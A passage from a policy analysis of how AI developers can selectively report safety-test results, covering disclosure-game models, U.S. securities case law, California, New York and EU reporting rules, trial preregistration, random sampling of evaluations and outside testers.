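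In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with evidence of a hazard are advanced. A warning adds 4 to the laboratory's payoff, and preparing it subtracts between 0 and 12, with every amount equally likely. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1. The rival benefits from speeding up if there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory behind the warning is advanced.

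| How often the rival speeds up after a warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory | What the rival would rather do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33% | 33% | 70% | Speed up |
| 61% of the time | 18% | 28% | 60% | Either |
| Always | 8% | 25% | 44% | Keep its pace |

Only the middle row is an equilibrium. If the rival never responded to warnings, advanced laboratories would warn as often as others, and responding would be worthwhile. If the rival always responded, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that responding would no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium, an advanced laboratory is therefore less likely to warn than another laboratory with the same evidence, and 73% of the laboratories that find a hazard and stay silent are advanced.

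When a warning is worth more to a laboratory, both kinds of laboratory issue more warnings, but the rival also responds more often, by just enough to keep the share of warnings from advanced laboratories at 60%. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see more of them, from the same mix of laboratories, and might not notice that the race had sped up. In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a faster rival raises it by 4. Warnings therefore do more harm than good when the rival responds more than three-quarters of the time, which happens when a warning is worth more than 4.95 to the laboratory.

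Without outside rewards, warnings in this model always reduce the risk of an accident. The laboratory pays for the warning and bears the loss from a faster rival, and its only benefit is the lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. It therefore warns only if the protection outweighs the danger from the faster race. This conclusion would fail if the race endangered people whose losses the laboratory doesn't share.

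A confidential channel to defenders helps even if it reaches fewer of them. Suppose a confidential report lowers the risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3 and is worth 3.75 to the laboratory instead of 4. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report then do so in confidence. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, down from 61%, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. The rival's response rate drops this far because an advanced laboratory gives up only 0.25 by reporting in confidence but loses 3 if the rival speeds up. If the rival sped up after more than 8% of public warnings, no advanced laboratory would issue one, and the rival would then have no reason to speed up.

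Ding chose these numbers for illustration and has no data on how often laboratories withhold warnings. The model also assumes that a warning reveals only the hazard, whereas Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its warning. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI did say it began work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere, which is some evidence that developers respond to news of one another's progress. The result also depends on the rival believing it can still catch up. If the lead looked too large, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to issue warnings.

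The charge of marketing assumes that a developer gains when others learn how powerful its AI system is, whereas Ding's model assumes the opposite. The same announcement may help the developer by attracting customers and investors and hurt it by spurring on a rival. A regulator therefore can't assume that a missing danger score was high without knowing which audience the developer cared about most.

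## Liability for a true but partial report

A developer that accurately publishes six good results and leaves out fourteen others has not lied, so a law that bans only lying does not apply. Lawmakers can also penalize misleading omissions. The developer can then avoid the penalty by publishing more or by publishing nothing.

### False statements, half-truths and silence

American courts have developed rules for this problem in securities law, which governs what companies tell investors. They distinguish false statements from half-truths and pure omissions. A *half-truth* is literally true but misleading because of what it leaves out, and a *pure omission* is silence about the whole subject. A child who has eaten an entire cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he "had dessert", and makes a pure omission if he says nothing.

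The cake example comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored liquid fuels, including a type of fuel oil with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5%, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this high-sulfur oil was shrinking, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued for fraud, pointing out that a separate regulation required companies to report known trends likely to affect their income.

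The court ruled unanimously that a pure omission cannot support a claim under the antifraud Rule 10b-5(b), even if the omission breaches a duty to disclose. The rule forbids leaving out facts that readers need to avoid being misled by the "statements made", so an investor must first point to a statement.

Moab answered that investors know companies must report known trends, so they take silence to mean that there are none. This resembles the unraveling argument. The court replied that Moab's reading would make the words "statements made" meaningless. Silence can therefore change what a rational investor believes without counting as a statement under the rule.

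The decision still leaves companies liable for some omissions. The Securities and Exchange Commission can punish companies that break its reporting rules. Under a different law, investors can sue if a registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities, omits a required fact. The court also declined to say when a partial statement is misleading enough to count as a half-truth.

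### Opinions that leave out their basis

Safety reports often end with an opinion, such as "we believe this model gives novices little help in building weapons". The U.S. Supreme Court addressed opinions of this kind in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers.

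The court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead, because a reasonable investor may assume that the company looked into the matter and that the opinion fits what it found. If Omnicare had consulted no lawyer, or its lawyers had advised the opposite, leaving that out could make the opinion misleading. If one junior lawyer had doubts and six senior colleagues approved, the company would not have to mention the doubts.

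A developer with fourteen unfavorable results out of twenty would have trouble arguing that its reassuring opinion fit what it knew. One unfavorable result out of twenty looks more like the junior lawyer's doubts, but the comparison is imperfect because a single test showing that a model can do something dangerous may outweigh nineteen that failed to show it.

Omnicare warned that this kind of liability would discourage companies from sharing their opinions. The court thought companies' wish to sell would outweigh that fear, and noted that they can protect themselves by explaining the basis for an opinion or admitting how tentative it is. Justice Scalia objected that someone who relies on an expert assumes only that the expert made the inquiry the expert thought adequate. This dispute would matter a great deal for AI safety tests, because developers and outsiders often disagree about how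 much testing is enough.

### Three ways to handle six good results

Suppose a company tells investors about its safety tests, and six of the twenty were reassuring.

If a company publishes six of its twenty results as "our results", it has probably told a half-truth, because readers will take the phrase to mean all its results. The court's example from contract law is a seller of land who mentions two planned roads nearby but not a third that might cut through the property. An investor would still have to show that the fourteen missing results would matter to a reasonable investor.

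The case is weaker if the company calls the results it reports "selected results". Courts read a statement together with the qualifications around it, and readers can infer from this label that there are other results, but not how many. In the example from the first section, a dangerous model would produce at least six good results about 1% of the time in eight tests and 58% of the time in twenty. The company could truthfully call the six "selected" whether it ran eight tests or twenty.

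Investors cannot sue a company under Rule 10b-5(b) for publishing nothing, even if another rule required a report, so silence carries the least risk under this rule. The rule protects only people who buy or sell securities, so a customer misled by a partial report would have to sue under a different law.

### When a penalty leads to silence

In *Greenwash* (2011), Lyon and Maxwell model a penalty for half-truths but not for silence. Their model is about companies that advertise their environmental successes and omit their failures, such as a cruise line that promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it.

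The model is a version of Shin's with two projects. Each succeeds with probability r, and the manager knows each outcome with probability θ. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. If the manager discloses one success and nothing else, an activist investigates. If the manager hid a failure, the activist may find out and punish the firm, for example by organizing a boycott. Let η (eta) be the average penalty for hiding a failure, including cases where the activist never discovers it.

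The penalty matters only to a manager who knows of one success and one failure. If the manager reports both, investors value the firm at 1. If the manager reports only the success, investors value the missing project at q, its chance of success in Shin's model, so the firm gets 1 + q, less the penalty η. If the manager reports nothing, both projects are missing and investors value the firm at 2q. The next table compares a firm with poor prospects and one with good prospects when θ is 0.5 and investors expect managers to hide failures.

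| What the manager reports | Poor prospects (r = 0.3) | Good prospects (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the success, no penalty | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| Only the success, average penalty of 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Both results | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 0.35 | 1.64 |

Without a penalty, both managers hide the failure. With a penalty of 0.5, the manager with poor prospects reports both results and the one with good prospects reports nothing. Investors then lower their estimate of silent firms with good prospects to 1.55, because some of those firms are now withholding a failure, but silence is still that manager's best choice. In general, a penalty large enough to stop half-truths leads to full disclosure if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and to silence if r is above it.

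Lyon and Maxwell warn activists that a campaign against greenwashing may therefore make firms with good reputations "clam up". But investors can learn more even when firms disclose less. For the firm with good prospects, the penalty raises informativeness from 0.30 to 0.43. Managers who report one success are no longer hiding a failure. Those who would have hidden one now stay silent, and silent firms are worth less on average. Investors gain only if they interpret silence correctly, which receivers in the experiments described earlier often failed to do.

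A better-informed manager is more likely to respond to a penalty by disclosing. If θ were 0.9 instead of 0.5, investors would value the firm with good prospects at only 0.95 if it stayed silent, and a large enough penalty would lead its manager to report both results. Managers in the model gain nothing by becoming better informed, so Lyon and Maxwell suggest that governments encourage firms to set up systems for measuring their environmental impact.

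Some evidence supports the more hopeful half of the theory. Lyon and Maxwell cite Patten's study of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which found that major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues after the spill. They interpret this as firms with substantial risks responding to closer scrutiny. However, the longer sections may not have contained more bad news, and the study does not test whether firms with good reputations disclosed less.

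### When damages make silence more valuable

A seller may face a lawsuit from the buyer instead of an activist's boycott. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) adds such lawsuits to the one-result model, in which a silent seller may be hiding a poor result or may have no result at all. If an investigation after the sale reveals that the seller was hiding a result, the seller must pay damages in proportion to the overpayment, which is the difference between what the buyer paid and what the buyer would have paid knowing the result.

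Let k be the damages a seller can expect to pay per dollar of overpayment. If investigators discover a quarter of hidden results and courts award twice the overpayment, k is 0.5. Suppose silent sellers receive a price P and a particular seller's result would bring a price v if disclosed. Hiding it earns P − k(P − v) on average. If k is below 1, this is more than v whenever P is more than v. Expected damages then offset only part of the gain from hiding a poor result, so at any given price sellers hide the same results they would hide without liability.

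The price itself does change. Someone who buys from a silent seller also gets a chance of compensation, and will pay more for that reason. The higher price tempts sellers with somewhat better results to stay silent too. Dye uses a normal distribution, but the effect also appears with the uniform distribution from the first section, where the threshold x now solves

p(1 − k)·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0

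The only change from the earlier equation is the factor 1 − k. The table assumes that 90% of sellers have a result.

| Expected damages per dollar of overpayment (k) | Share of results that sellers hide |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| Above 1 | None |

Larger damages therefore lead to less disclosure until k passes 1. Beyond that point, hiding a poor result loses money on average, and sellers disclose everything. If investigators discover only one hidden result in ten, courts must award more than ten times the overpayment to reach that point. Dye notes that investors in securities cases usually recover far less than they lost. The abstract of the published version, *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2017), reports that a higher chance of detection can also reduce disclosure.

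Dye also predicts that when damages rise, an owner who can keep part of the asset sells more of it, because the increase in the price buyers pay a silent seller outweighs the added liability. Dye also expects a seller who can improve the asset before selling it to invest more, since a better asset is less likely to produce a result worth hiding. Higher damages could therefore improve products even though sellers disclose less about them.

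The perverse effect on disclosure arises only if the buyer receives the money. If the state collected it as a fine, buyers would have no reason to pay more when a seller stays silent. A fine proportional to the overpayment would leave disclosure unchanged as long as k was below 1. A fixed fine would increase disclosure, because it also falls on sellers near the threshold, who gain very little by hiding their results. With an expected fine of 0.1 for hiding any result, the share of hidden results in the example would fall from 24% to 15%.

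### When bad news may come out later

Dye's seller decides once, but a company with a product on the market must keep deciding whether to reveal what it knows. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a firm whose value can rise or fall at any time. Only the manager sees these changes, and he can reveal bad news for free but proving good news is costly. While the firm's value is low, outsiders may discover the bad news at any moment, and a manager who hid it then faces costly litigation.

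Suppose hidden bad news has a 10% chance of coming out each month and would cost the firm 50 if it did. Hiding it for another month then costs 5 on average. The manager stays silent as long as the higher share price is worth more than 5 a month. But the longer the silence lasts, the more investors suspect that the firm's value has fallen, so the price drops until the gain from hiding is 5 a month. From then on, managers with bad news reveal it at random times, just often enough to stop the price from falling further.

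Managers with bad news cannot all reveal it at once. If they did, investors would take silence as proof of good news and a silent firm's share price would jump, so each manager would do better to stay silent.

The threat of litigation therefore leads some firms to disclose bad news early. Silence then becomes a better sign, because some of the firms with bad news have already disclosed it, and firms with good news are less willing to pay to prove it. Marinovic and Varas count this as a benefit because it saves the cost of proof. The benefit is doubtful for safety tests, because a regulator usually needs the details of the tests, while investors in the model only need to know whether the firm's value is high or low.

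### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 avoids one weakness of these penalties by requiring the largest AI developers to publish a report. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, with an effective date of January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. Those earning less than $500 million have lighter reporting duties, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

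A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the developer's transparency report must also cover the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results and any involvement of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information is enough. The law firm ZwillGen adds that developers may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers send a state office confidential summaries of their assessments of models they use only internally.

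SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* notes that the state attorney general enforces the law. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

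Under these rules, a large developer that released a model and published nothing would break the law, but it is less clear whether one that published six of twenty results would. If the other fourteen tests were part of its assessments under the framework, leaving out their results would probably breach the reporting duty, even if the developer labeled the six "selected results". The developer might reply that a brief overall summary covered them. If the fourteen were not part of those assessments, only the ban on misleading statements would apply, and the developer could argue that it acted in good faith. Developers write their own frameworks, so they have some control over which tests the reporting duty covers.

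The penalty is also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. Unless bad publicity adds much to the penalty, η in Lyon and Maxwell's model would be close to zero, and the developer would keep hiding failures. Dye's perverse effect should not arise, because a civil penalty does not compensate the readers.

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed its final amendment in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It creates a state office that can write further rules.

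The RAISE Act requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists seven required items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, none of which is a test result. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework much like California's. The attorney general can sue large developers that fail to report or make false statements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

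New York appears to have moved away from penalizing omissions directly. The National Law Review describes what seems to be an earlier version, which barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in the documents it required. The law firm Davis Polk describes a ban closer to California's. It covers false or misleading statements about the framework and has the same good-faith exception. If the final text does not mention omissions, the attorney general may have to show that omitting the tests made something the developer published misleading, much as an investor must after *Macquarie*.

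### Proving that a withheld test exists

Nobody can enforce these rules against a partial report without first learning that the other tests took place. Under *Omnicare*, an investor must identify particular facts that the company left out, which the court admitted is "no small task". It is not enough to complain that the company did not reveal the basis for its opinion.

A later accident shows that a model was dangerous, but not that the developer knew. In Shin's example with ten projects, the manager knew each outcome with probability 80%. If a project missing from the report later turns out to have failed, there is a 20% chance that the manager did not know of the failure when reporting, so a court that held the manager liable for every such failure would be wrong one time in five. Lyon and Maxwell similarly argue that activists can punish selective reporting only if they can find out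 what the firm knew when it made its report.

Employees are often the best source of that information. Marinovic and Varas cite the drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion in a settlement that covered its failure to report safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia. Four employees had told the government about two internal studies that the company had concealed. SB 53 protects employees who go to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law, according to the summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. But employees can reveal only tests that the company ran, and Dahm and colleagues found that stricter enforcement can discourage testing.

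Rewards for whistleblowers cannot eliminate concealment either. Marinovic and Varas extend their model to include a whistleblower who can investigate the firm at some cost and earns a reward for proving that it hid bad news. Some firms hide bad news in equilibrium, however large the penalty. If none did, the whistleblower would have nothing to find and would stop investigating, which would make hiding bad news safe.

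## Reporting rules that limit selection

Reporting rules can make missing results easier to notice, or stop the developer from choosing which results to report. A useful assessment of any such rule identifies which of the five premises behind unraveling it restores and how a developer could evade it.

The weakest rule requires a fixed number of results, such as six biological tests in every report. It restores none of the premises, because the developer still picks which six to report. It only stops the developer from reporting fewer, and preventing that helped readers very little in the simulation based on the urn experiment.

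### Naming the tests in advance

A regulator can instead name the tests that every report must include. Readers then know these results exist, so if one is missing, they can tell that the developer has withheld it. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) study a sender who can prove only some of what it knows. They show that in some circumstances, limiting the sender's choice of what to disclose makes its disclosures more informative.

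In the letter-grade example, if the regulator names the tests, buyers see grades that nobody picked for being good, so those grades are as informative as grades drawn at random. The table compares how informative these grades and the seller's best grades are.

| Tests the seller runs | One named grade | Seller's best grade | Three named grades | Seller's best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
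| 50 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Naming in advance the tests to be reported helps a great deal when there are fifty tests, but it loses information when there are ten tests and room for three grades. Even then, buyers can interpret the seller's best three grades correctly only if they know there were ten tests. They don't need to know the number of tests to interpret grades from tests named in advance. A developer that can easily rerun automated tests has many results, and readers can't tell how many, so naming the tests in advance should usually help.

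The developer can respond by preparing for the named tests. If it trains a model to refuse the kinds of question on the list, the danger score falls, but the model may still help someone who words a request differently. A fixed list also misses dangers that the regulator did not think of. The rule also has to specify the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, or the developer can still choose them.

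### Reporting everything, or a summary of everything

A duty to report every result raises K to N. This restores the premise that the sender can show everything it holds, but only if someone has time to read it all. Few readers would read all 1,200 results in the earlier example of a developer that tests ten versions of a model.

A summary can save most of that effort. Suppose each test reassures 30% of the time if the model is dangerous and 80% of the time if it is safe. Six reassuring results, taken at face value, favor safety by 360 to 1, but a report that six of twenty tests were reassuring favors danger by more than 100,000 to 1. If the tests are independent and interchangeable, the full list of results adds no evidence beyond that count.

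An average over twenty tests for different hazards can look low even if one test shows that the model could help build a weapon. A developer that may choose between an average, a median and a pass rate can also report whichever looks best. The rule therefore has to specify how developers summarize their results, and for dangerous capabilities the summary should include the highest score.

Publishing everything would also raise the security concerns discussed earlier. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, published as the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers.

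The guidance also sets a minimum for any evaluation report: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. Stating conflicts of interest helps readers work out which conclusion the sender favors, another of the five premises. The minimum does not include how many other tests the evaluator ran, so an evaluator who ran twenty tests could follow the guidance in full for six and never mention the other fourteen.

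### Registering tests before they run

Preregistration means recording, before any results are known, which tests the sender will run and report. It restores the premise that the receiver knows what the sender holds. If a developer registers twenty tests and reports six, anyone who checks the register can see that fourteen results are missing.

Registration can also stop selection within a test. A drug trial may measure twenty outcomes, such as heart attacks, blood pressure and deaths. If the drug does nothing, and each outcome independently has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. If researchers must name their main outcome beforehand, the chance that this outcome shows a significant benefit by luck is only 2.5%.

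Medicine has the longest experience with such rules. American drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial plans before the trials start and report all the main trial results when they apply for approval. The FDA has therefore known the whole pool of results, while doctors, who mostly read journals, have not.

Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of antidepressant trials with the journal articles about them in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). The records covered 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that suggested success, and 3 were published as failures. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared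 successful, while the FDA judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The drugs' effects looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. The comparison could not show whether the companies withheld the failures or the journals rejected them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants in an update with the same main title. By then, leading journals had begun to require registration, and a 2007 law required it for many trials. Effect sizes in the table are differences between drug and placebo, in standard deviations.

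| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 12 | 4 |
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Trials without a positive result that journals reported as such | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The update classifies one of the older trials differently from the original study. Reporting improved, but registration may not be the only reason, because lawsuits and bad publicity had also made companies more careful. The sample is also small, and all eight of the newer trials with missing or misleading reports concerned two drugs, so a few managers' decisions could explain those reporting failures. The remaining inflation in effect size disappears if the analysis covers only doses that the FDA clearly approved.

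Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied selection within trials using 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

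Missing trials are unlikely to explain the drop, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, and hiding failures would have raised the later success rate. The best evidence that registration explains it is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to pick the main outcome afterward, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

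But other things changed around 2000, and there was no comparison group of unregistered trials in the later period. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an existing treatment, which would have made a benefit harder to find. However, new heart drugs were becoming rarer, so the later trials may have tested weaker treatments. The dates are also a problem, because 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the main US registry opened. Those trials were registered after they had begun, though before publication.

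Companies have found ways around registration. Two failed trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine appeared in journals only as a single combined article, which reported success after changing the planned method of handling patients who dropped out. Using the planned method, Turner and colleagues found a combined effect of 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Other companies don't file their results. By the time of the update, the US government had forgone more than $5 billion in fines it could have collected under the 2007 law.

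More than 300 journals now offer Registered Reports, in which editors decide before a study begins whether to publish it. This removes the reward for a favorable result, and therefore the reason to report results selectively. But Turner and colleagues note that the major medical journals have been slow to adopt the format.

### Registering AI tests

An AI developer can run an automated test in secret, see the result and then register the test as if it were new, which would be hard to do with a drug trial. The developer could run fifty tests, register the six that came out well and run those six again. The register would show six tests with six results and no sign of the other forty-four.

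One solution is to register a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study in which researchers tried out their methods on 14 existing models and registered the final protocol on March 25, 2026. The protocol fixed which future models would count, so the researchers could not pick convenient ones later. They then tested six models that companies released after that date. This works well for outsiders, but a developer has early versions of its next model long before release and can test those first. The developer could register its plan before training begins, though results from earlier models would still help it guess which tests will go well.

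Several recent proposals would bring registration to AI, though none binds developers. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues for mandatory registration and notes that AI research venues do not currently require it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites PREP-Eval, a protocol by María Victoria Carro and colleagues for registering and reporting AI evaluations. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the checklist for chemical and biological tests, a developer earns full credit on one item only if it says which results would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered that interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. This would answer the complaint that developers can call almost any score reassuring.

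Registration also takes work, because plans change. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) asks evaluators to register the full set of test settings before running anything, log every amendment and keep negative results. Its own log has 147 amendments. Readers can see each change, but someone still has to judge whether any of them made the results more favorable.

### What counts as one test

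A register reveals N, the number of tests run, only if everyone counts tests the same way. The study of future models applied 11 configurations to each of its 14 existing models on two tasks. That could count as two tests (one per task), 22 (one per configuration on each task) or 308 (one per configuration of each model on each task). A developer could register "a virology test", run it in 308 ways and report only the lowest score.

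Counting every run goes wrong in the other direction, because runs of nearly the same test give nearly the same score and leave little to choose from. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and every pair has correlation ρ. Picking the lowest of n scores then lowers the reported score, on average, by

√(1 − ρ) × m(n)

standard deviations, where m(n) is the average excess of the highest of n independent scores (2.00 for 27 scores, as in the leaderboard example). For 1,000 runs m is 3.24. If ρ is 0.9, the developer can lower its score by 1.02 standard deviations, about as much as it could by choosing from four independent tests. A reader who knew only that there were 1,000 runs would be far too suspicious, and one who knew only that they were all "one test" would not be suspicious enough.

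A workable rule could treat one set of questions as one test, and require the developer to register every setting it will try and how it will combine the scores. The report would give the number of runs and the lowest, median and highest scores. For a dangerous capability, the highest score should decide the outcome. Extra runs can raise that score but not lower it, so the developer gains nothing by repeating the test until it gets a low score. This gives the developer a reason to run the test as few times as possible, so the rule also needs to require a minimum amount of testing.

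*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists undisclosed prompts as a threat separate from selective reporting of outcomes. The distinction is useful because a developer that reports every outcome it registered can still have chosen its prompts after seeing the results they produced.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines several of these rules. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and the large-scale dangers they may create, which EU law calls systemic risks. Developers choose whether to sign, but those that don't must meet the same legal duties in another way. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer that signs must send the EU's AI Office a model report that includes:

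- all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks
- a description of how testers ran and scored each evaluation and got the model to perform at its best, with comparisons across model versions and settings, and with human scores where these apply
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a larger number if the office asks
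- the reasons why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- any available reports from the outside evaluators involved, or a justification for having used none.

Developers must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. If the office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but must send an interim report immediately. Developers must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and must keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release.

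The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Developers must publish a summary only if and insofar as it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary includes high-level descriptions of the results, and the developer may remove commercially sensitive information. The public could therefore get a very different picture from the AI Office, as doctors who read journals did from the FDA in the case of the antidepressant trials.

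The FDA received trial plans before the trials began, but the AI Office receives the model report after the tests, and the reporting requirements don't include registering each test beforehand. The developer initially decides which results are "relevant". It might leave out a quick test on an early version of the model, reasoning that later tests replaced it. The office can ask for the underlying records, but it has to suspect that something is missing or check at random.

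These rules became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined $300 million at the 3% rate, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24 and has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

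Staff time may be a tighter limit than the law. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs who led the chapter's drafting had called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A duty to disclose everything restores the fourth premise only to the extent that those staff can read what is disclosed.

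### Random samples and test logs

Random samples let a small staff check a large report, but they reveal common problems much more reliably than rare ones. If a model got a low danger score because it refused 60% of the tasks, five random samples have a 99% chance of including at least one refusal. If the model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, five samples have only a 10% chance of including one, and a hundred samples have an 87% chance.

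Under the Code, the developer draws the samples, so it could keep drawing until it got a favorable set. In the example with refusals, about one in a hundred sets of five samples contains no refusal, and a computer could find one in less than a second. Each sample in that set would be genuine, even though the developer had selected the set. The AI Office could prevent this by choosing the sample numbers itself after the developer has listed its results.

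An inspector who samples only from the reported evaluations can't find one that the developer left out. To find omissions, the inspector needs to sample from a log of every test the developer ran and check whether each sampled test appears in the report. If the log lists twenty tests and the report omits fourteen, a random sample of three will include at least one omission 98% of the time. If the report omits only one, the sample will miss it 85% of the time. A brief inspection is therefore likely to catch a developer that hides most of its results, but the inspector would have to read the whole log to reliably catch one that hides a single alarming result.

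The developer could also keep tests out of the log. This is harder if its computers record each run automatically than if staff write the entries afterward, and even harder if an inspector can compare the log with records of computing time. But the developer could still have a contractor run the first round of tests elsewhere.

### Outside testers

Outside testers can produce results that the developer doesn't control. The Code requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. "Independent" means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. After release, developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate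 against evaluators who follow the rules or, except in rare cases, delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

Readers can't judge an outside test without knowing how much the tester could see and who paid. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for this information. It covers who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also covers the reasons, assumptions and limitations behind the audit. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they described each item, not for the quality of the audit. The average was 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how auditors were chosen and paid, which only three reports covered at all and none covered fully.

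A tester with the opposite bias to the developer's can help even if it also reports selectively. Suppose errors in test scores are independent and normally distributed. A developer that reports the lowest of 50 scores understates the danger by 2.25 standard deviations on average, and a critic who reports the highest of 50 overstates it by the same amount, so the midpoint between them is right on average. If the critic can do only five runs, the average overstatement is 1.16 standard deviations and the midpoint is about half a standard deviation too low. Free access for outside testers matters partly because it helps them do as many runs as the developer.

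A second source may also change what the developer itself discloses. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) extend Dye's one-result model to several senders in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Their main finding is that the effect of a second sender depends on whether disclosing or hiding costs more.

Suppose readers who hear nothing from a developer think there is a 50% chance that its model is safe. A developer with a bad result privately puts the chance at 40%, so hiding the result gains it 10 points. An outside tester with an even chance of establishing the truth would cut the average gain to 5 points, because the developer's silence doesn't affect what readers believe when the tester succeeds. If the risk of fines for hiding is equivalent to a loss of 7 points, adding the tester leads the developer to disclose a result it would otherwise hide.

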